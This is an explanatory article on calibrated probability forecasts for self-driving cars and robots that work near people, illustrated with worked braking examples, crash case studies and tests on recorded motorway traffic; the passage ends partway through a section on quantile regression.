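# Calibrated uncertainty as a basis for safe collaboration between AI agents and people

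## What calibrated uncertainty is and why working with people requires it

A forecaster is calibrated when the probabilities it states match how often the events happen. Of the events to which it gives a 10% probability, about 10% occur. Calibration matters for machines that move and work among people because they have to act before they know what those people will do. A self-driving car, for example, cannot wait to see whether the driver in the next lane will cut in, so it estimates the probability and brakes or carries on accordingly.

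*How Self-Driving Cars Use Probability* (Davey, 2017) describes a warning from Stefano Ermon, a computer scientist at Stanford University. If the probability that another car will cut into the lane is 0.1, but the self-driving car's software estimates it at 0.01, the result might be "a fatal decision".

Ermon did not assign losses to the outcomes in the example, but invented ones show how the error causes harm. Suppose that braking causes a loss of 1 unit in time and comfort, and that a crash causes a loss of 50. Suppose also that every cut-in leads to a crash if the car has not braked, and that braking always prevents the crash. If p is the probability of a cut-in, not braking has an expected loss of 50p, while braking has a loss of 1 whatever happens. The car should brake when 50p is greater than 1, so when p is above 0.02. More generally, the threshold is the loss from braking divided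 by the loss from a crash.

The true probability that a driver cuts in is 0.1, well above the threshold for braking, but the car's estimate of 0.01 is below it, so the car does not brake. Over 100 such encounters, ten drivers cut in on average, and the ten crashes cost 500. Braking every time would have cost 100. Based on the car's estimate, the expected cost of not braking was only 50.

The error matters because it changes what the car does, not because it is large. An estimate of 0.03 would also be badly wrong, but it would be harmless because the car would still brake. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025), a study of weather-dependent decisions, makes the general point that good calibration is essential where two actions have equal expected losses. Raising the penalty for a crash to 500 lowers the threshold to 0.002, so Ermon's car brakes after all, but the dangerous errors then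 concern much rarer events, which are harder to check. An event with a probability of 0.002 has about an 82% chance of never occurring in 100 encounters.

### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

For yes/no events, Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, give the standard definition. Let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let p(x) be the forecast in situation x. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated if

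E[y | p(x) = v] = v

for every value v that it ever states. In words: collect all the occasions on which the forecast was v, and the event must have happened on a share v of them. Ermon's car fails this test. On the occasions when its forecast was 0.01, the share was 0.1.

Many forecasts are instead about a quantity, such as how far the car ahead will travel in the next two seconds. In *Accurate Uncertainties for Deep Learning Using Calibrated Regression*, Kuleshov, Fenner and Ermon (2018) call such forecasts calibrated if the outcome falls below the forecast's p-quantile in a share p of cases, for every p between 0 and 1. The range between the 5% and 95% quantiles must then contain the outcome 90% of the time. The share of cases in which the outcome falls inside the stated range is its coverage. Kuleshov and colleagues observed that nominal 90% ranges from neural networks often had coverage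 other than 90%, and they proposed recalibration, a correction fitted after training.

Coverage is an average, so it can hide differences between conditions. If half the driving is on wet roads, a range that contains every outcome on dry roads but only 80% of outcomes on wet ones has 90% coverage overall.

Sharpness is how narrow a forecast's range is, or how close its probability is to 0 or 1, regardless of what actually happens. It is useful only when the forecast is also calibrated. The forecast of Ermon's car is a problem because it is very sharp but not calibrated.

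Calibrated forecasts are safe to act on because they come with two guarantees, which *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) calls "no surprises" and "no regrets". No surprises means that the average loss matches what the forecast implied. No regrets means that no other rule for turning the same forecasts into actions would have done better. Ermon's car has neither guarantee. It incurs a loss of 500 where its forecast implied 50, and a rule of braking at a forecast of 0.01 would have incurred only 100. The guarantees hold for a calibrated forecast because, among the occasions with forecast v, the event happens on a share v. The expected loss that the agent computes for each action is therefore the true average loss, so the action it picks as having the lowest loss does have the lowest loss on average.

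The guarantees hold for any table of losses, which makes calibration useful when several parties share a forecast. In Gopalan and Hu's example, someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day, and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one, should take it whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. A person deciding whether to turn off the sprinklers has different losses and so a different threshold, but can use the same forecast. Likewise, a passenger, a remote operator and a car's planning software can all use the same calibrated forecast, though they will weigh delay against danger differently. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that if taking the forecasts at face value is the best policy in every decision problem, the forecaster is calibrated.

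### Measuring calibration

Calibration is usually shown in a reliability diagram. *Socrates Loss* (2026), a paper on training classifiers, describes how to make one. The scale from 0 to 1 is divided into bins of equal width, each forecast is put in its bin, and each bin becomes a point with its average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, the points lie on the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means that the event happens more often than forecast, and a point below it means less often, as *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) explains. Ermon's car produces a single point for "cuts in", with a forecast of 0.01 and an observed frequency of 0.1, which is above the diagonal. The same error plotted for "stays in its lane" has a forecast of 0.99 and a frequency of 0.9, which is below the diagonal, so underestimating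 the danger and being overconfident about the expected outcome are the same mistake.

*V-ECE* (2026) cites 2017 tests that found deep neural networks systematically overconfident, and reports that later designs only partly corrected this.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance between forecast and observed frequency, weighted by how often each forecast occurs. For Ermon's car it is 0.09. Gopalan and Hu show that ECE can change greatly when the forecasts barely change. In their example, two situations are equally common, and the event always happens in one and never happens in the other. A forecast of 0.5 for both is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero. Changing the forecasts to 0.501 where the event happens and 0.499 where it doesn't raises the ECE to 0.499. Binning doesn't fix the problem, because the binned error is then either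 zero or nearly one half, depending on whether the number of bins is odd or even. Any report of an ECE should therefore state the binning used.

Proper scoring rules instead grade each forecast against its outcome so that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier. His 1950 score for a yes/no event is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is zero only when p = q. The logarithmic score, −log of the probability given to what actually happened, is also proper but penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Ermon's car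 averages 0.098 on the Brier score, against 0.090 for a forecaster that states the true 0.1. On the logarithmic score the gap is much wider, 0.470 against 0.325. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently.

### Why calibration is not enough

Now suppose half the drivers cut in with probability 0.01 and half with probability 0.19, so the average is still 0.1. A forecaster that assigns 0.1 to every driver is perfectly calibrated, but it makes the car brake for all of them, for a total loss of 100 per 100 drivers.

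A forecaster that can tell the two groups apart is also calibrated, and acting on its forecasts leads to a smaller expected loss. The car keeps going past the 50 careful drivers, for an expected crash loss of 50 × 0.01 × 50 = 25, and brakes for the other 50, which adds a loss of 50, for a total of 75.

The two forecasters will give different probabilities for the same driver without either being miscalibrated, because each averages over a different collection of drivers. What the second has and the first lacks is discrimination, the ability to separate cases that turn out differently. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, uses an old result from weather forecasting to split the average of any proper score into three parts:

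score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

The last part is the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall average. The Brier score and the losses from braking for the mixed population of drivers are as follows.

| Forecast | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score | Cost per 100 drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 for everyone | 0.0081 | 0 | 0.0981 | 500 |
| 0.1 for everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 100 |
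| 0.01 or 0.19, by group | 0 | 0.0081 | 0.0819 | 75 |

Correcting the overconfidence and learning to tell drivers apart improve the Brier score by exactly the same amount, but the first reduces costs by 400 and the second by 25. The score does not depend on where the braking threshold lies, so even a proper score is an incomplete guide to safety.

Improving calibration alone can also make a model less accurate. Resin re-examined a correction method that an earlier study had praised for its low calibration error, using seven image classifiers and CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories. The method cut miscalibration to less than a tenth of what it had been, but it also cut accuracy from 77.5% to 48.3%. A smoother correction reduced miscalibration less but kept accuracy at 77.3%.

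Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, and *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that it does not show which individual forecasts a user can trust. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a medical predictor that is calibrated over all patients but wrong for those with a particular history, who are too few to affect the overall result. Multicalibration is a stronger standard that requires calibration within each of many chosen subgroups, but it helps only with the subgroups that somebody thought to include.

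### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty about people has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from real variation in behaviour. Even someone who knows that a certain kind of driver cuts in 19% of the time does not know whether the next one will. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A car that has encountered only five drivers of a new kind has too little data to determine whether they cut in 5% or 40% of the time, and observing more of them would help.

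The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than their definitions suggest. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) observes that what one model treats as irreducible noise may be structure that a richer model can resolve. In the example of the two groups of drivers, the 0.1 may look like randomness to a car that records only position and speed. If the car also recorded how each driver had behaved over the last minute, it might be able to predict some of what had looked random. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, also notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

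Researchers disagree on how to measure the epistemic part of uncertainty. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) describes a learner that has narrowed its models to two, one in which an event is certain and one in which it is impossible. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is maximal if the term means disagreement among the models it has not ruled out, but almost zero if it means the number of those models. A figure for a machine's epistemic uncertainty therefore means little without the definition used.

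More data doesn't always help either. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a case where all the training data come from one kind of situation, in which outcomes are coin tosses. In a second kind of situation, a hidden fact completely determines the outcome. A single observation from the second kind reveals that fact, but no amount of data from the first does. *Navigating uncertainty* (Cooke, Lingam and colleagues, 2026), an interdisciplinary paper on self-driving vehicles, mentions a similar case, in which a prediction model was trained in the UK, where people drive on the left, and then used in the Netherlands. Training it on another million miles of UK driving would probably do little to improve its predictions there.

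The car also can't simply rely on an internal signal to warn it when it is uncertain. A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree, but Young proved that under some kinds of training the disagreement shrinks to zero even though the epistemic uncertainty remains.

The distinction doesn't affect a single decision about whether to brake. An even chance that the driver belongs to the 0.01 group or the 0.19 group amounts to a probability of 0.1, so the car should brake. The distinction matters when the car can find out more before it decides. Knowing the group lowers the average loss per driver from 1 to 0.75, so that knowledge is worth up to 0.25. Watching the driver for another second is worthwhile if the delay adds a loss of 0.1, but not if it adds 0.4. If every driver had the same probability of 0.1, there would be no group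 to discover, and watching longer to identify one would have no value.

### Three uses in dealings with people

The most direct use of an uncertainty estimate is to choose how cautiously to act. The braking rule minimises the average cost. Cooke and colleagues call this risk-neutral planning and note that it is vulnerable to rare events. Some planners prepare for the worst case within stated bounds. Others cap the probability of a bad outcome, or give extra weight to the worst few percent of outcomes. The last two methods depend on the tail of the forecast, which is where Ermon's car goes wrong.

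*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar rule for robots that work within reach of people. For each possible action, the robot predicts a lower bound on its safety margin, such as the gap between the contact force and the force a person can tolerate. In validation trials, the actual margin should fall below the bound in no more than a chosen share of cases, say 5%. The robot takes an action only if the bound is above zero, and otherwise switches to a prepared fallback. The rule depends on this check against trials, because if the margin falls below the bound 20% of the time, a positive bound does not reliably show that the action is safe.

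Too much caution also causes failures. Cooke and colleagues describe a car on its way to the airport that skips every motorway exit because it insists on staying far from other vehicles. Pagliarani and colleagues likewise criticise robots that halt or withdraw so often that nobody can work with them, and they want tests to show that caution subsides once the uncertainty has gone. These are reasons to ask for calibration and not merely pessimism, since a forecaster that always exaggerates danger would avoid the crashes Ermon describes but be useless as a partner.

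A second use is deciding when to ask a person or hand over control. As with watching a driver a second longer, asking is worthwhile if the answer could change the action and the benefit outweighs the interruption. Asking people is especially valuable because they often have the information the machine lacks. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that the uncertainty in an ambiguous request to a language-model agent looks irreducible while the agent has only the text, but that asking the user a question can make it reducible. The machine must first register its uncertainty, though. An estimate of 0.01 would give Ermon's car little reason to ask anyone.

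The third use of calibrated uncertainty is to tell people how much to rely on the machine. A passenger who hears "99% sure" from a system that is right 90% of the time will sometimes look away when they should be watching. Bystanders also judge a machine's confidence, mostly from how it moves. Cooke and colleagues describe a pedestrian who cannot tell whether an approaching car has seen them and so hesitates at the kerb. The hesitation makes the pedestrian harder to predict, which increases the car's uncertainty. A car that clearly shows it intends to yield could stop this cycle. They also propose that a vehicle estimate its own uncertainty, adjust its caution to match and communicate the result, but they present this as a hypothesis. Experiments are needed to find out how people respond to stated confidence.

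### An accurate model and accurate inference

A probability such as Ermon's 0.01 comes from two steps, and an error in either can make it wrong. The first step is to model the situation, including which drivers are nearby, how they behave, and what the road is like. The second step, inference, computes the probability of a particular event from that model. Davey uses black ice as an example of a modeling failure, because no reasoning system can make a safe decision if the model leaves it out. Ermon warns in the same article that poor reasoning can also lead to catastrophe, even when the model is correct.

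Inference is hard because possibilities multiply. If each nearby driver has two possible intentions, two drivers give four combinations and twenty give more than a million, even ignoring speeds and timing. In 2015 Ermon won a $250,000 grant to work on inference from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. According to the project summary, Future of Life Institute's *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents* (2023), exact methods were accurate but could not handle large problems, while approximate methods could handle them but in most cases gave no guarantee of how large their errors might be. Ermon proposed methods that would scale and also provide "certificates" of accuracy, similar to those engineers produce when they formally verify a computer chip. In slides on *Robust probabilistic inference engines for autonomous agents*,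 Ermon adds that the methods should handle extreme, unsafe events and suggests borrowing techniques from logic and optimisation.

In the braking example, suppose that the model implies a probability of 0.1. If a certificate guarantees that the computed figure is within a factor of two of that, the figure lies between 0.05 and 0.2, and the car brakes in every case. A guarantee within a factor of ten is too loose, because it allows a figure of 0.01, at which the car would not brake. Such a certificate can't correct an error in the model, however tight the guarantee is. If the model wrongly assigns a probability of 1% to a driver cutting in, exact inference will return 0.01 with a proof attached, and the car will have the same ten crashes.

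## Four crashes after a wrong prediction about another road user

Ermon's cut-in example is hypothetical, but self-driving cars have hit other road users after wrongly predicting what they would do. Official reports or company statements describe four such crashes in some detail: with a city bus in Mountain View in 2016, a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018, an articulated bus in San Francisco in 2023, and a pickup truck being towed in Phoenix later that year. A similar crash in Las Vegas in 2025 led to a recall.

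### Wrong numbers, missing outcomes and lost doubt

A miscalibrated probability is a wrong number for an outcome that the model includes, like the 0.01 in Ermon's example. A missing hypothesis is an outcome that the model leaves out, so the car plans as though its probability were zero.

The gap between 0.01 and zero matters because new evidence can raise a low probability but not a zero. Suppose the driver in the next lane starts to drift towards the line, and drivers who are about to cut in do this 20 times as often as others. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a cut-in rise by a factor of 20, from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of about 0.17. That is far above the braking threshold of 0.02, so the car brakes. If the starting probability is zero, it stays at zero however far the driver drifts. Engineers can also correct a wrong probability by comparing forecasts with outcomes, but they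 have to think of a missing outcome before they can add it.

A crash can also follow a good forecast if its uncertainty doesn't reach the software or person that has to act. Suppose the prediction software gives a probability of 0.1 that another vehicle will cut in, but passes only the most likely outcome to the planner, the software that chooses the car's movements. The planner receives "stays in its lane" and carries on, just as it would have if the probability were 0.01. Uncertainty can be lost in the same way between the car and a human operator whose job is to step in.

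Companies rarely publish the probabilities their cars computed, so identifying the failure behind a crash requires some inference from how the company described the error and what it changed afterwards. A single crash is also weak evidence that a probability was wrong. If a car correctly gives each bus a 1% chance of not yielding, about one in 100 still won't yield, and investigators mostly see the encounters that ended badly.

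### Mountain View, February 2016

*Scenes from the streets* (2016), a monthly account from the Google project that later became Waymo, describes a crash on 14 February 2016. A Lexus SUV with Google's self-driving system was preparing to turn right off El Camino Real. The right-hand lane was wide enough for two lines of traffic, so the car pulled over to the kerb side to let others pass. It stopped when it detected sandbags near a storm drain in its path. After some vehicles had passed, it began angling back towards the centre of the lane at about 2 mph and hit the side of a bus travelling at 15 mph.

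The car had detected the bus but predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead. According to CIO's *Google explains why its self-driving car crashed into that bus*, Chris Urmson, who led the project, said at a conference that the car had also estimated that the bus did not have enough space to get through, and so predicted that the driver would stop. The Google test driver, watching the bus in the mirror, also thought it would slow or stop and did not intervene.

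Pritchard (2016), in *Video shows Google self-driving car hit bus*, reported that none of the 16 people on the bus was hurt and that the bus sustained $2,000 to $3,000 in damage. Pritchard also noted that several cars ahead of the bus had driven past the Lexus when the light turned green. The bus evidently had room to pass too, unless the Lexus moved out from the kerb. The prediction therefore depended on the bus driver foreseeing that move, but Google supposed that the driver expected the car to stay put.

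The software seems to have underestimated the probability that the other vehicle wouldn't yield. It could represent a vehicle that doesn't yield, since it had waited for others to pass. Google reviewed the crash and thousands of variations on it in simulation, then changed the software to reflect that buses and other large vehicles are less likely to yield than other vehicles.

A car can be calibrated overall and still make this error, just as the medical predictor was wrong for a small group of patients. In an invented example, ordinary vehicles fail to yield 1% of the time, buses fail to yield 10% of the time, and one vehicle in 50 is a bus. The average is then about 1.2%, below the 2% threshold from the braking example, so a car that used that average for every vehicle would pull out in front of every bus. Google's cars had also started hugging the kerb only several weeks before the crash,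 so they may have had little experience of getting back into traffic from there.

The wrong starting probability may not be the whole explanation. According to Google's accident report, reproduced in *Google Self-Driving Car Caused its First Accident* (Crowe, 2016), the collision came about three seconds after the test driver decided that the bus would give way. A bus that brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, takes about 3.4 seconds to stop from 15 mph, so a bus driver who meant to stop would have been slowing for most of that time. Urmson said that the cars made predictions ten times a second, which allows for about 30 new predictions as the bus kept coming. A car moving at 2 mph can stop within inches. Google did not publish how the predicted probability that the bus would give way changed over those seconds. Either it stayed too high despite the evidence, or the planner did not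 act on the change in time.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its self-driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recorded data. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows in unusual detail what the software predicted.

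Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class and its tracking history, meaning the positions where the sensors had already detected it. Every class except "other" had typical goals. For example, the software normally assigned a vehicle in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane. It classed objects it could not identify as "other" and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history.

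| Seconds before impact | Class given to the pedestrian | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
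| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, every path the software predicted for her stayed out of the car's way. The software then planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking in, but 0.3 seconds later that plan no longer worked.

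At this point the software recognised an emergency. In a separate design decision, Uber had made it wait one second before acting if avoiding a collision required harder braking than the system's limits allowed, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. During that second, the software would check the hazard or the operator would take over. But the software did not alert the operator until 0.2 seconds before impact. At the same time, it planned to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to make a crash less severe. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

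One failure here was that the software did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still have predicted such a path from a person's observed movement, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian, which it never did in this case. People at Uber knew that pedestrians might cross away from a crosswalk. The company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered them. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

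The software also did not account for its uncertainty about what the object was when predicting its path. The repeated changes of class were a sign of that uncertainty, but the software predicted only one path for each new class. Each time the class changed, it discarded the object's earlier positions, which were most useful when the class was uncertain. Two positions a second apart would have shown that something was moving across the road towards the car's lane, whatever it was.

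The early errors probably did more harm than the one-second delay. Within the system's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, a car at that speed needs about 140 feet to stop. The recorded speeds imply that the car was still about 160 feet from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, so a correct prediction at any time in the first three seconds after detection would have come early enough for the car to stop. By 1.2 seconds before impact, only about 73 feet were left. Braking from then on within the same limits would have cut the impact speed only to between 30 and 40 miles per hour.

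The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and was looking down from 6 seconds until about 1 second before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or lessen the impact, and it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of operators as contributing factors. The lack of a warning does not excuse the operator, whose job was to watch the road. But Uber relied mainly on the operator to respond in an emergency and designed the system without an alert to say that one had begun. In a simulation by Volvo, the SUV's factory-fitted warning system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving, would have alerted the driver 2.5 seconds before impact.

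Uber's later changes closely match these failures. The software now keeps an object's tracking history when its class changes, and it treats crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. Uber also removed the one-second delay, allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash, put a second person back in each test car and left Volvo's safety systems on. When Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted the crossing and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself on a known scenario, so the result gives little evidence about other outcomes the model might still have left out.

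### San Francisco, March 2023

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. Eleven days later, Cruise filed *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. Manufacturers use a Part 573 report to notify NHTSA of a safety defect. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually new software, which the company may have installed before filing.

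The bus pulled out of a stop ahead of the Cruise car, whose sensors at first detected both sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one from view. The bus then slowed. The software treated the hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it, so the car braked too late. Cruise said in a public statement that the car hit the bus at about 10 mph and that the bus's behaviour had been "reasonable and predictable".

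Once the front section was out of sight, the forecast of its speed should have become less certain with every moment. If a bus brakes at 2 metres per second squared for two seconds, it ends up 9 mph slower, and 4 metres behind where it would have been at a constant speed. A calibrated forecast would have widened to cover that range. The rear section was also in plain view and slowing down, which was a direct clue that the front was slowing too, because the two joined sections cannot move at different speeds for long.

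Cruise left the field for the cause blank in its filing, and the description there does not establish which kind of failure this was. If the software treated braking by the hidden front section as possible but very unlikely, seeing the rear section slow should have raised that probability quickly, as the drifting driver does in the Bayes example. The prediction persisted despite this evidence, which suggests that the software did not account for a hidden front section that brakes, or gave it so little probability that the result was the same. Some part of the software may also have detected the slowing without the planner ever receiving that information.

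The recall covered 300 vehicles, and Cruise had updated them all by 25 March, two days after the crash. A software release on 12 January had introduced the faulty feature, so the fleet had used it for ten weeks before this crash, the only one that Cruise attributed to it. Evidence that the predictions were calibrated before that release would not have shown whether they remained calibrated with the new feature.

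### Phoenix, December 2023

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the tow truck was driving straight ahead in a center turn lane, with the pickup angled behind it and partly in the next lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left side hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions happened at low relative speed and caused no injuries.

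A towed vehicle normally follows roughly in line behind the vehicle pulling it. This pickup was being towed backwards, so its front wheels, which steer, were at the rear. They were turned to one side, which kept the pickup out to the side. Waymo reported that its software might wrongly predict the motion of a vehicle in this position, but did not say what the software had predicted. A plausible guess is that it predicted the pickup would swing back into line and clear the lane.

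The software probably had no hypothesis that matched this case. Waymo described the combination as exceptionally rare, meaning that its cars would seldom meet such a truck. But once a car did meet it, the chance of a wrong prediction may have been close to 1, as two crashes within minutes suggest. If two human drivers each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of hitting the pickup, both would hit it one time in a million. The two Waymo cars ran the same software, so their mistakes weren't independent, and a situation that led to a wrong prediction in one was likely to do so in the other.

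A model could reserve some probability for outcomes that nobody has listed, but the reserve would have to grow when a scene looks strange, as it surely does when a pickup is travelling backwards and half out of its lane. A fixed reserve would not work well. With the losses from the braking example, 3% for "something else that leads to a crash" would exceed the 2% threshold everywhere, and the car would brake for every vehicle it met.

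Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. It filed the recall on 16 February 2024, after discussing the collisions with NHTSA on five dates. (The filing dates the company's decision to report to 7 February 2023, evidently an error for 2024.) The report does not describe how the new software handles towed vehicles, so readers can't tell from it whether Waymo added the missing motion to the model or programmed its cars to keep further away from any towed vehicle.

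### Las Vegas, April 2025

On 8 April 2025, an empty robotaxi operated by Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas. No one was hurt. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes a situation in which another vehicle edges out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stops. At speeds above 40 mph, the robotaxi might make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that the vehicle would keep going, and plan its own path accordingly. By the time the prediction proved wrong, it could be too late to avoid a crash.

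James (2025), in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident*, quoted the company's account of the collision. The robotaxi slowed and steered right because it predicted that the car would continue into its lane. The car stopped to let it pass, and the robotaxi then braked hard, but too late.

Zoox's wording suggests a miscalibrated probability. A car creeping out of a driveway can either go on or stop, and the software is unlikely to have left out stopping. Zoox also referred to confidence, which depends on how much probability the model gives one outcome over another. Zoox did not publish the probability, and NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall refers only to "an inaccurate prediction", so the evidence for overconfidence rests on the company's own description.

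The Zoox robotaxi was too confident that the other driver would move into its lane, whereas Ermon's car gives such an intrusion too little probability. The mistake was dangerous because the robotaxi steered around the other car, which was safe only if that car drove on. If a crash again counts as a loss of 50 and braking as a loss of 1, steering is better than braking only when the chance that the other car stops is below 2%. A robotaxi that puts this chance at 1% will steer, even if the true figure is 20%.

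Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles after the crash. Two days later it had found through simulation and analysis that the problem arose only above 40 mph, and it resumed service in areas where speeds stayed below that. By 17 April all 270 affected vehicles had new software. The filing gives no reason for the threshold, but one likely reason is that a faster car has to act on its predictions earlier. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 45 mph needs more than three times the distance it needs at 25 mph.

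Some similar later recalls involve perception rather than prediction. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns software that could lose track of a person right next to the vehicle, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns software that might not detect heavy smoke. An earlier recall is more relevant because it shows that reacting too strongly to a possible danger can cause harm. Zoox reported that in April 2024 one of its test vehicles in Las Vegas braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it, and a motorcycle trying to overtake hit it from behind.

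## How often human drivers do the improbable: tests on recorded traffic

Recordings of ordinary traffic can show how often predictions about drivers fail because, unlike a handful of crashes, they include uneventful encounters. Researchers can fit a model to some of the recorded drivers, use it to predict a region that each of the other drivers will stay within, and count how many leave theirs.

The violation probability, δ, is the chance that a driver leaves the region. If δ is 0.01, about one driver in 100 should leave. A car that stays out of the region avoids that driver with a probability of at least 1 − δ, but only if the model's δ is correct. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) tested whether common models get δ right and found that they failed at the very low values that safety requires.

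### Why δ has to be so small

Suppose a guarantee covers ten seconds of driving at a time. With a δ of 0.001, one period in 1,000 contains a violation, or about one every 2.8 hours of driving. Cheng and colleagues estimate from US accident statistics that human drivers achieve a δ below 10^-7, and they argue that self-driving cars need about 10^-8. At that rate, a car driving non-stop would have one violation about every 32 years, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would have one about every 12 days.

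The lowest δ in the planning research they surveyed was 0.001, and for several types of model it was 0.01 or 0.05. The research therefore fell short of their target by at least five orders of magnitude.

The target is stricter than a crash rate alone would require, because not every violation leads to a crash. The self-driving car may be far from where the other driver goes, or it may have time to brake. If only one violation in 1,000 led to a crash, a δ of 10^-5 would keep crashes to one in 10^8 periods. But engineers who rely on that margin have to know how often violations lead to crashes, which also depends on human behaviour.

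Engineers often make a very reliable system by combining independent parts that are each less reliable. Cheng and colleagues accept this approach for sensors but not for predictions of human behaviour. A camera and a radar may fail for different reasons, but two models that learned from the same drivers are likely to miss the same unusual manoeuvre.

### The test on German motorways

The test used highD, a collection of vehicle movements that drones recorded above German motorways. It covers 16.5 hours of traffic at six locations and more than 110,000 vehicles. Cheng and colleagues cut the recordings into ten-second pieces. The model was given the first two seconds of each piece and the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, and had to predict the other eight seconds. The researchers counted a violation only if the driver left the predicted region within two seconds, because a real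 car would have made a new plan by then.

The task was also easier than it would be on the road. For every driver in the test, the training data included other drivers in similar surroundings who had stayed within two feet of the same path for the first two seconds. Every test situation was therefore familiar, so distribution shift could not explain the models' errors. The models also received the lane each driver would end up in, which a real car has to predict.

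The measure of success was the ratio of observed to expected violations. If δ is 0.001 and the test includes 100,000 drivers, 100 should leave their regions. If 1,000 leave, the ratio is 10 and the model is overconfident. A ratio below 1 means the regions are larger than they need to be.

Most neural networks that forecast motion represent uncertainty with a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. On the highD data, the Gaussian was roughly accurate for δ of 0.01 and above, but highly inaccurate below that. Cheng and colleagues report that, across the models they tested, estimates for rare events were often wrong by several orders of magnitude. Combining two, three or four Gaussians, which can represent drivers with different goals, did not help at low δ. The noisy-rational model, which assumes that people usually choose good actions but sometimes err, reduces to a Gaussian in this test and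 has the same problem.

A test of this size can refute a very low δ but can't confirm one. Among 100,000 drivers, a δ of 10^-8 implies 0.001 expected violations. A single violation would be 1,000 times the expected number, while zero violations would be unsurprising even if the true δ were 10^-6. The recordings show that the Gaussian greatly underestimates the probability of rare behaviour, but they don't establish the true probability.

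To find out whether more data would help, the researchers generated artificial points from known distributions. They fitted a Gaussian to 10,000 points and tested it on ten million more from the same source. It performed very well when the source was Gaussian. When they added uneven noise to the source, violations at low δ were about ten times as frequent as expected, and more training data did not reduce the error. With evenly distributed noise, the Gaussian instead made the regions too large.

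### Learning the region without assuming its shape

Quantile regression does not assume a Gaussian distribution. It looks for a small region that contains a share 1 − δ of the training trajectories, whatever their distribution. On the highD data it did much better than the Gaussian for δ above 0.1, but its accuracy fell quickly below that.

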